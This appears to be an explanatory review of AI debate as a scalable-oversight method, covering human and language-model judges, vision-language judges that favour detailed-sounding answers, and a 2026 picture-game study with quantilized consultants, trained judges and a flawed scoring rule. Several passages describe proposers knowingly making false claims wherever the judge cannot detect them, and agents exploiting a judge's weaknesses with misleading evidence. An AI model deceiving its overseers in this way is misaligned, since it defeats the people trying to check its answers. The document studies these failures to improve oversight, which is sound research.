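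In other runs, the researchers told models to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic, to bring their starting accuracy closer to that of the human group. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then went from 52.3% before the debate to 50.8% after it. It rose slightly when the model had a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it had a false one, so the debate strengthened whichever belief the model was given. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. But unlike a person who simply knows nothing about airliners, a model told to believe something false may defend that belief because of the instruction, not because it finds the arguments unconvincing.

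The judges in this study could see everything in the debate, and no article was hidden, but much of the difficulty for the human judges was still a lack of facts. Reasoning alone could not tell them whether the US government restricted supersonic flights in the 1970s. The debaters could also invent facts, since no program checked their claims against a source. The human result therefore combines the knowledge gap and the ability gap with unreliable evidence, which makes it more like real supervision but less useful as a test of premise 3.

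### Seeing the picture and judging by the words

A judge can also fail when it has the information and ability it needs. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, studied models that compare two written answers to a question about a picture. The study involved no debate. In one example, someone asks for the name of a park shown in a photograph. The correct answer says that the picture doesn't show the name. The other answer gives a name and claims it is inscribed on a bench. The judge prefers the second answer, even though the same model, when asked directly, recognises that the name can't be determined.

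Zou and colleagues tested how much the judges relied on the pictures by removing them. On two benchmarks, no model's accuracy fell by as much as five percentage points. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with human raters 66.5% of the time with the pictures and 65.5% without them. Two of the smaller models did slightly better without the pictures.

The judges were mostly responding to how informative an answer seemed, or how much explanation and detail it offered beyond a minimal reply. On the same benchmark, accuracy in the main comparison was 40.6 to 59.0 points lower when the more informative answer was wrong than when it was right. Length explained only part of this difference, which for GPT-4o fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points when the answers were equally long. These figures depend on GPT-4o to decide which answer was more informative and on human raters to decide which was better.

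As a remedy, Zou and colleagues propose that the judge first correct both answers against the picture, then compare each with the corrected version. This improved performance by up to 9.8%. The judges evidently had some ability that they weren't using, so they didn't necessarily need more pixels or a more capable model.

Hiding a picture to create a knowledge gap changes little if the judge pays little attention to the picture anyway. The experimenter may then blame missing information for errors that the judge would also have made with a full view. This problem doesn't arise for the sparse classifier in the digit game, which receives only pixels and can't prefer an answer because it sounds detailed. A liar can exploit that preference when the judge is a human or a language model.

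### What else changes with the gap

These results count against premise 3 as a general rule. Evidence that debate helps a judge who lacks the material is not enough to predict that it will help a judge who has it. The better-supported claim is that, when the judge can see the material, debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at recognising errors and the judge checks what the critic says. However, no study here proves that the kind of gap causes the difference, because several other things change with it.

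Judges often have more room to improve when information is hidden from them. A judge choosing between two answers about a story it hasn't read starts near 50% accuracy, so almost any relevant quotation will help. Many judges of problems they can see in full already do much better than that without a debate, so debate can add fewer points and a confusing argument can do more harm.

The tasks differ too. Stories often contain several clues to an answer, while a proof or program may depend on one line. This is premise 1's distinction between robust and fragile questions, and it could produce different results even if both judges lacked the same thing, whether knowledge or ability. The hidden-text tasks also protect the judge with certified quotations, which people judging debates about airliners did not have.

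The 2024 study found little benefit on visible text compared with the judge alone, while the 2026 gains of 14 to 16 points are measured against consultancy. Debate also beat consultancy on visible text in 2024, so the two studies disagree less than they appear to. They also used very different models, and Claude Opus 4.5, a "weak" judge in 2026, is far more capable than any of the 2024 debaters. The 2026 critic could agree with a correct answer, whereas the earlier debaters always had to defend opposite sides. Any of these differences might explain why visible problems now look more promising.

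A cleaner experiment would keep the questions, debaters and judges the same and change only what the judge lacks. The stories Michael and colleagues used would suit it well, because the dataset's hard questions are ones that most readers got wrong with only 45 seconds to look at the story, but that readers with unlimited time got right. Researchers could run the same debate before a judge who has no story and before one who has the whole story but only 45 seconds to use it. They could match the two groups by accuracy without help and see whether debate improves both equally. This would still test only one kind of ability gap, since another hour might let a hurried judge reach the right answer but wouldn't help one who can't follow the argument.

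## The 2026 rerun with fairer comparisons and trained judges

In the 2018 digit game, Irving and colleagues compared debate only with random pixels. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a 2026 study posted on the forum LessWrong without peer review, also compares debate with consultancy, and some of its judges learn from the games they judge. These changes make it the best available test of premise 5, that the gain comes from the mechanism that is supposed to make debate work at scale. The study is also relevant to premise 4, that a classifier makes the kinds of errors a person would make.

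### A proposer that chooses its own answer

The experimenters used three picture datasets with ten classes each, MNIST (digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes and shoes) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They divided each picture into 36 square patches, showed the judge four and blacked out the rest. That gives 58,905 possible masks per picture.

They also made a "whitened" version of each collection, in which every class has the same average picture and the same correlations between pixels. A classifier that only adds up weighted brightness values can do no better than chance on these pictures, so the judge has to use more complicated patterns. But whitening transforms each class differently, which may leave new traces of the class in the picture. A network given whole pictures classifies whitened clothes more accurately than the originals (97.0% compared with 90.5%).

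The judge is again a sparse classifier. After training on random masks, it names the right digit 60.6% of the time from four random patches. The experimenters also tested a helper that starts with the answer of the full network, which sees the whole picture, and finds the four patches that make the judge most confident in that answer. With this helper, the judge's accuracy on digits rises to 99.2%, the same as the full network's. But a helper with a false answer could search for convincing patches in the same way.

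In 2018, the experimenters assigned one agent to the truth and the other to a lie. In 2026, an agent called the proposer sees the whole picture and names whichever class will get the highest score from the judge, true or false. Let J(c | m) be the probability the judge gives to class c after seeing mask m. Under consultancy, the proposer chooses the class and mask with the highest J(c | m). In a two-turn debate, it names a class and reveals two patches, A, and the opponent then reveals two patches, B, to lower the judge's score for that class. With perfect play, the proposer names the class

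c* = argmax_c max_A min_B J(c | A ∪ B).

In the four-turn version, the agents take turns revealing one patch at a time. For a frozen judge, the experimenters calculated perfect play exactly on all 10,000 test pictures, which removes the doubts about weak search in the earlier digit games.

The experimenters treat selection accuracy, here the share of pictures on which the proposer names the true class, as their main measure.

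### Adjusting the agents' strength

A consultant that searches all 58,905 masks will find any that confuse the judge. To measure how much harm this does, the experimenters varied the agents' strength by quantilization, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks its options and picks one at random from the best few instead of always taking the best. This limits the damage from rare, harmful options, because an agent that picks at random from the top tenth is at most ten times as likely to choose any particular option as one that picks at random from all of them. If one mask in 10,000 is badly misleading, this agent shows it in at most one game in 1,000 on average.

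In the picture game, the consultant averages the judge's score for each class over that class's best k masks. It names the class with the highest average and shows one of that class's k masks at random. With k = 1, the consultant has full strength. With k = 58,905, it names the class with the highest average over all masks and shows a random mask. In a debate, each agent picks at random from its best k moves on every turn.

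The following invented scores for a picture of a 5 show how the proposer's strength can change its answer.

| Class | Average over all masks | Average over the best 1,000 masks | Best single mask | Perfect two-turn debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (true) | 48 | 90 | 97 | 44 |
| 8 | 20 | 84 | 99 | 18 |

At full strength, the consultant names 8, because one unusual mask makes the judge almost certain of an 8. A consultant with k = 1,000 would rarely get to show that mask, so it does better by naming 5. In a debate, even a full-strength proposer names 5, because the mask needs four particular patches and the opponent controls two of them.

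### An average of many glimpses

The next table gives results at full strength against the frozen judge. The column for one random mask shows how often the judge names the right class, and the next four columns show selection accuracy. The last column gives the accuracy of the network that sees whole pictures.

| Pictures | One random mask | Average over all masks | Consultancy | Two-turn debate | Four-turn debate | Whole picture |
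|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| Digits, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| Clothes | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| Clothes, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| Photographs | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| Photographs, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

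Debate beats consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points. On whitened clothes, the full-strength consultant's answers are less accurate than the judge's own guesses from four random patches.

The column of averages suggests that these results are a less clear success for debate than they appear. A proposer that names the class with the best average score, without trying to select evidence, is right on 93.5% of the digits with no opponent. *My personal research agenda version 1*, an earlier 2026 post that uses the same game on digits, reported about 95% for debate and 90% for consultancy, and took this as validation of the basic set-up.

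The judge is right 60.6% of the time, but averaging its verdicts over every possible set of four patches gives answers that are right 93.5% of the time, because the average draws on the whole picture. A patch that makes a 5 look like an 8 affects only some of the sets, and the others outweigh it. The judge couldn't calculate this average during a game because it sees only one set, but the proposer can.

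The comparison at full strength is also unfair to consultancy, because its selection accuracy falls steadily as the consultant gets stronger. When each protocol is run at its best strength, with proposer and opponent equally strong in debate, consultancy does about as well as the average over all masks. Debate exceeds that average by 2.9 points on whitened clothes, 1.9 on digits and less than one point on the other four collections. On whitened clothes, debate closed about 12% of the 24.5-point gap between the average and the network that sees whole pictures. On the original photographs, it closed about 2% of the corresponding gap.

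The experimenters conclude that the opponent acts mostly as a regulariser, which in machine learning means something that keeps an optimisation process away from extreme solutions. It stops the proposer from relying on rare masks that exploit the judge, which brings the answers back to roughly what the judge would have favoured on average. There is little sign here that an opponent lets the judge settle questions far too hard for it to judge alone, which was the hope behind debate.

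Their results with unequal agents support this reading. The weakest opponent reveals patches at random. Making the opponent stronger improved the proposer's selection accuracy only slightly, and made no difference on the whitened photographs with four turns. Much of the benefit may therefore come from letting the proposer choose only half of the patches, whether a strong opponent or a random draw selects the rest.

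A defender of debate could reply that an opponent's purpose is to prevent an agent from exploiting the judge. This is reasonable, because averaging works so well only when random evidence is informative. If a hundred mathematicians each read three random pages of a 300-page proof with one false step, almost none would see the error, and their average verdict would be nearly worthless. An opponent that pointed to the false step would be far more useful. The experimenters acknowledge this limit, giving the example of picking random lines from a book to answer a specific question. Their result is evidence against the stronger explanation of why debate works on pictures, but it doesn't show how debate would compare with random checks on a proof.

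Judge accuracy gives a different ranking. At each protocol's best strength, the judge is more accurate under consultancy on four of the six collections. On five of the six, making the consultant stronger first helps the judge, because the evidence is clearer, and then harms it, because the consultant exploits the judge's weaknesses. Accuracy peaks 78% to 95% of the way to full strength. In a debate, the opponent uses half of the patches to make the proposer's class look wrong, even when that class is right. A stronger opponent therefore makes the proposer's answer slightly more trustworthy and the judge's own verdict less so. The experimenters suggest giving the proposer three patches and the opponent one, but they have not tried it.

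### Judges that learn the game

The frozen judge, like the one in 2018, treats everything it sees as randomly selected evidence. The theory of debate assumes a judge that is limited only in computation and can account for how the evidence was selected. If debate beats consultancy only when the judge cannot do this, the reason it wins may not apply to better judges.

The experimenters therefore trained a separate judge for each protocol. One round of training works as follows:

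1. The agents search for their best play against the current judge.
2. The judge sees the patches they reveal and gives each class a probability.
3. The training program compares these probabilities with the true class and adjusts the judge to make the true class more likely on that evidence.
4. The agents search again, this time against the adjusted judge.

The judge tries to minimise the average of

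−log J(y | play(J)),

where y is the true class and play(J) is what the agents reveal when they face judge J. The judge appears twice in this expression because changing it also changes the evidence it receives. A judge that learns to ignore one misleading mask will meet the next most misleading one.

Training was stable, probably because only the judge learns. The agents are search procedures that respond perfectly, within their limits, to any judge. Real debaters are models that must also learn, so the two sides can keep adapting to each other without converging. In *My personal research agenda version 1*, two networks learned noughts and crosses by playing each other, and simple simultaneous training was unstable and gave the worst results. Training was most stable when each network sampled four earlier versions of its opponent and practised against the strongest.

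A full search after every adjustment would have taken too long, so the agents in these experiments considered only 1,296 plays per picture. The consultant examined 1,296 random masks. In the two-turn debate, the proposer considered 36 pairs of patches and the opponent 36 replies to each. In the four-turn debate, the agents considered six patches at each turn (6⁴ = 1,296).

Some judges saw only the patches, as in 2018. Others also saw the classes that the agents had named, which is closer to real oversight, where a supervisor knows what answer is being discussed. The experimenters tried three rules for the opponent, which either named no class and only attacked the proposer's, named a class before the patches appeared, or named one afterward. When it named a class, it tried to raise the judge's score for that class relative to the proposer's.

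For each debate judge, they also trained a shuffled control judge that saw the four patches the agents selected in random order, so it could not tell who had revealed each one. If the adversarial structure matters, a judge that knows who revealed each patch should do better. The table shows the results for digits with two turns.

| Protocol | Judge accuracy, named classes hidden | Selection accuracy, named classes hidden | Judge accuracy, named classes visible |
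|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | – | 94.4% |
| Debate, opponent names no class | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| the same, shuffled | 87.0% | 91.4% | 94.1% |
| Debate, opponent names a class before the patches | 58.4% | 93.8% | 94.0% |
| the same, shuffled | 57.9% | 94.3% | 93.3% |
| Debate, opponent names a class after the patches | 87.8% | 88.1% | 94.1% |
| the same, shuffled | 86.8% | 92.1% | 93.8% |

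When the judge saw the named classes, debate scored 93.3% to 94.1% and consultancy 94.4%, so adding an opponent did not help. On whitened clothes, two-turn debate scored 75.3% to 76.1% and consultancy 75.5%. Debate again had no clear advantage, although there was plenty of room for improvement, since a network that sees whole pictures scores 97.0%.

Training the judge and adding an opponent seem to solve the same problem. On whitened clothes, selection accuracy was 50.6% with the full-strength consultant and a frozen judge. Adding an opponent raised it to about 73%, and training the judge without an opponent raised it to 75.5%. The two figures come from different searches, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with the opponent mostly compensating for weaknesses in the judge that training removes.

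The shuffled controls support the same conclusion. When the judge could not see the named classes, knowing who had revealed each patch added 5.3 points in two-turn debates where the opponent named no class, and 11.5 points in the four-turn version. The experimenters suggest that the judge may have used the order of the patches only to guess which digit the proposer had named, which would be a simpler explanation than the adversarial mechanism. Once the judge could see the named classes, the advantage over the controls nearly disappeared, and in some cases the controls did better.

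### A judge that mostly believes what it hears

With the named classes visible, judge accuracy and selection accuracy were almost identical in every condition. The judge had learned to accept the proposer's answer nearly every time. This was not necessarily a failure of oversight, because the proposer was usually right and had an incentive to be.

If the judge believed every claim equally, the proposer could name any class and get the same score. Training prevents this by penalising the judge whenever it trusts a false claim that the patches could have exposed. The judge learns to give such claims lower scores, so the proposer, which seeks a high score, avoids them. The judge still accepts most claims as given, but the proposer has an incentive to be honest about whatever the judge can check.

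The proposer has an incentive to be honest only where the judge can detect lies. Even with the best judge that training can produce, some false claims will score higher than the truth, and the proposer will make them although it can see the whole picture. Under consultancy on whitened pictures of clothes, this happened on about a quarter of the pictures. More training wouldn't help, because the judge has already learned whatever it can from four patches. Debate left about as many lies undetected as consultancy did, although the opponent was supposed to reveal patches that expose more of them.

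In another version, the judge was trained to give only the probability that the proposer's class was correct, instead of a probability for each of the ten classes. Selection accuracy fell to between 9.8% and 10.3% for ten of the thirteen judges, which is what random answers would achieve, and the best of the others reached 20.4%. The judge's training error still fell steadily, so that measure alone would not have revealed the failure. One possible explanation is that the judge learned to call every claim 10% likely. If the proposer is right a tenth of the time, that estimate is well calibrated, but it gives the proposer no reason to prefer the truth.

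### When both agents name the same class

The table above shows that judge accuracy fell to 58.4% when the opponent named its class before the patches appeared and the judge couldn't see either class. This is slightly below the 60.6% that the original judge achieved with random patches. Selection accuracy was still 93.8%.

A flaw in the rule causes this. The proposer's reward is the judge's score for its class minus the judge's score for the opponent's class. Suppose the picture is an easy 5 and the proposer names 5. Any other digit would probably lose, so the opponent's best choice is also to name 5. The difference is then zero whatever the judge sees, so neither agent has a reason to reveal a useful patch. As a result, the judge receives effectively random evidence on the pictures where the evidence for the truth is strongest.

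An obvious remedy is to require different answers, as Irving and colleagues did when they assigned one agent to lie. The experimenters advise against this for real applications because it can be hard to tell whether two answers differ. Two proofs may use different words for the same argument, and two business plans may agree on everything except an unimportant date. A rule that rewards difference could lead the agents to vary their answers superficially.

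They propose instead that the opponent name its class only after the reveal. The proposer then earns zero if its class has the highest score on the patches shown, and less than zero if another class scores higher. The proposer therefore needs its class to score highest, while the opponent still has a reason to look for patches that favour another class. On digits, this rule raised judge accuracy from 58.4% to 87.8% when the named classes were hidden from the judge. It made almost no difference when they were visible, because the judge could read the proposer's answer.

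This flaw could also affect debates between language models. If both models agree on the answer and the reward depends only on which answer the judge prefers, a better explanation doesn't increase either model's reward. The flaw follows from the scoring rule, so the picture game isn't needed to prove it exists, but the game shows how badly the flaw can damage the evidence.

### One bit for every patch

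Agents in a picture game can only reveal evidence, while real debaters can also explain it. The experimenters tested a very limited form of explanation by letting the agents attach one bit, a 0 or a 1, to every patch they revealed. The bits had no agreed meaning at the start, but if the judge and the agents found a useful code during training, the agents could use it to share some results of their own work with the judge.

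For each protocol, the experimenters trained one judge with the bits and one without, and the agents searched the same number of masks in both cases. A judge that ignored the bits would play the same game as one that never received them, so any gain must come from the bits. The table gives judge accuracy when the judge could see the named classes and the opponent named its class last.

| Protocol | Clothes, whitened: without bits | With bits | Photographs: without bits | With bits |
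|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 73.5% | 72.5% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| Two-turn debate | 71.7% | 71.9% | 45.9% | 45.4% |
| Four-turn debate | 63.8% | 63.6% | 43.8% | 44.0% |

The bits brought no clear benefit anywhere. The agents used them and the judge responded to them, but in debates 70% to 87% of the information in the proposer's bits repeated the class it had named, which the judge already knew. Under every protocol, less than 4% of the information in any bit was about the true class and not already revealed by the claim.

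A judge with a pure knowledge gap has little use for explanations, but the proposer could have used its bits to report on hidden patches, which would have helped if the judge could trust the reports. The experimenters leave open whether no trustworthy code exists in this game or training failed to find one. Either way, four bits convey much less than an argument that a program fails on a particular input, so the null result is weak evidence about debates in ordinary language.

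### Small networks, sampled search and informative patches

The strongest objection to the results with trained judges is that the equal search budget may have favoured consultancy. All protocols examined 1,296 plays, but a consultant could pick the best of 1,296 masks, while the proposer in a two-turn debate could pick the best of only 36 pairs. More choice seems to help when judges are trained. When the experimenters cut the number of masks from 1,296 to 324 in the runs for the one-bit test, consultancy's selection accuracy on whitened clothes dropped from 76.6% to 73.6%. In the one comparison on photographs where both protocols searched 144 masks, two-turn debate scored 46.0% and consultancy 44.9%, a difference that the experimenters estimate is not statistically significant.

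Limited search may also explain why four-turn debate did much worse than two-turn debate with trained judges, scoring about 89% on digits and 65% to 68% on whitened clothes when the judge could see the named classes. This result was puzzling because more turns should help if longer debates let the judge settle harder questions. But with the frozen judge, where the agents searched exhaustively, the two versions were almost equal. In the sampled version, an agent choosing one patch at a time saw only six options per turn, and the search covered less than 0.1% of the possible four-turn games, which could hide any benefit from the extra turns.

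The trained judges were small networks and may not have learned the best policy available to them. On digits, the consultancy judge scored 95.8% when it saw only the patches and 94.4% when it also saw the proposer's class. Extra information wouldn't lower the accuracy of a judge that used it optimally. The judges that saw the named classes had a narrower network, which probably explains the drop. A larger judge might therefore also have learned to use the opponent's patches better.

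With digits, the consultant is already honest about 94% of the time when facing a trained judge, so adding an opponent can't improve much. The experimenters recommend checking, before any comparison, whether the best strategy under consultancy is deceptive. Elasky and colleagues measured gains over consultancy with language models, but it's similarly unclear from those gains alone whether the critic helped the judge reason or only limited a persuasive consultant.

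### To freeze the judge or to train it

Irving and colleagues froze their judge because training it requires someone to supply the right answers, and debate is meant for questions where nobody has them. The 2026 experimenters trained theirs because debate might otherwise win only by compensating for the judge's weaknesses. Both reasons are good, but the first matters for testing whether debate works when nobody knows the answers, and the second for testing whether debate still has an advantage once the judge is trained.

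Researchers can use a frozen judge to study what would happen if agents optimised against a judge that nobody could correct, which is close to the situation a company would face when using debate on open problems. Training the judge lets them test whether an opponent still helps when the judge understands the game and has learned from its mistakes. The 2026 study concedes that this training is not a realistic protocol. Its digit judges went through the training pictures ten times and learned the true class after every game, whereas a mathematician might wait years to find out whether one verdict was right.

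The result with trained judges is still relevant to realistic protocols because it shows what caused the gain. If the opponent mainly protects a poor judge, protections that take fewer resources, such as random checks or weaker agents, may work as well wherever random evidence is informative. A developer who can't improve the judge may still want the opponent's protection. With the frozen judge, full-strength debate stayed close to the average over all masks, while consultancy lost up to 22.8 points, so debate was much less sensitive to how strong the agents were.

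The two approaches can be combined. *My personal research agenda version 1* says that an opponent might learn to beat an entirely untrained judge every time by claiming that the proposer's plan will cause human extinction. It suggests retraining the judge on tasks with answers that people can verify, even if the debates also cover other tasks. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes fine-tuning the judge to agree with human verdicts on a small collection of debates. That needs no answer key, but the judge will learn people's mistakes along with their good sense.

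In 2023, Anthropic tried training a judge on questions with known answers. Radhakrishnan's report, *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, describes debates about long passages that the judge could not read. The debaters were two copies of a version of Claude 2, Anthropic's model. Each wrote one argument for a different answer without seeing the other's, and a program checked their quotations. The debater model received a higher reward when the judge favoured its answer more strongly. At the same time, the judge learned to predict the correct answers from the arguments, using 1,586 training questions.

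| Training steps | Judge with the arguments | Judge with only the question and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The figures come from 500 questions that Anthropic had kept out of training. The second judge also trained on the correct answers but did not improve, so the first judge had probably learned something about assessing arguments, not just how to guess better. The first judge also became less likely to side with the more persuasive debater when that debater was wrong. But a rise of 4.6 points on 500 questions is modest, and without a consultancy comparison, nobody can say whether debate caused it. A judge trained on a single consultant's arguments might have improved just as much.

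Anthropic's plan for the next stage addresses the conflict between freezing and training. Researchers would train the judge on many tasks with known answers, then freeze it and let the debaters continue training on a new kind of task. They would also know the answers to the new task but use them only for scoring. If accuracy rose as the debaters improved, the judge's skill would have carried over to questions on which nobody had corrected it. The 2026 study trained and tested each judge on the same kind of pictures, so its results can't show whether a judge trained on digits would be good at judging debates about clothes.

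### A network's errors and a person's

The frozen judge fails because a search can try every mask on it and keep the most misleading one. A liar could not try 58,905 versions of an argument on the same mathematician, because she would remember the earlier ones and lose patience. A language model judge does not remember earlier attempts or lose patience, so agents in training can present arguments to it millions of times. The frozen classifier is therefore a better substitute for an AI judge than for a human one.

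People also know that debaters select their evidence. A mathematician shown three flawless pages of a 300-page proof by someone who wants it accepted will wonder whether the other 297 contain errors. The frozen classifier can't allow for this, so it is probably misled by some selections that a person would discount. But it has no belief bias and isn't affected by a confident tone, and training it on more games doesn't add these weaknesses.

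The most important difference may be how errors combine. The classifier's errors depend on which patches it sees, so most of them cancel out in the average over all masks, but human errors may not cancel out. Suppose 101 mathematicians each have a 60% chance of judging a proof correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all share a prejudice that misleads them on the same 40% of proofs, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, no matter how many mathematicians are asked.

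If people shared a prejudice, the average would be a much weaker rival to debate than it was on digits. An opponent might then do far better by showing people the evidence they overlook, or it might fail completely because their prejudice could stop them from taking that evidence seriously. Researchers could already begin to measure how closely the frozen judge's errors match people's. The 2026 experimenters have published the judge's scores for every mask, so anyone can pick out the masks that fooled it most badly, show them to a few hundred people, and count how many make the same mistake.
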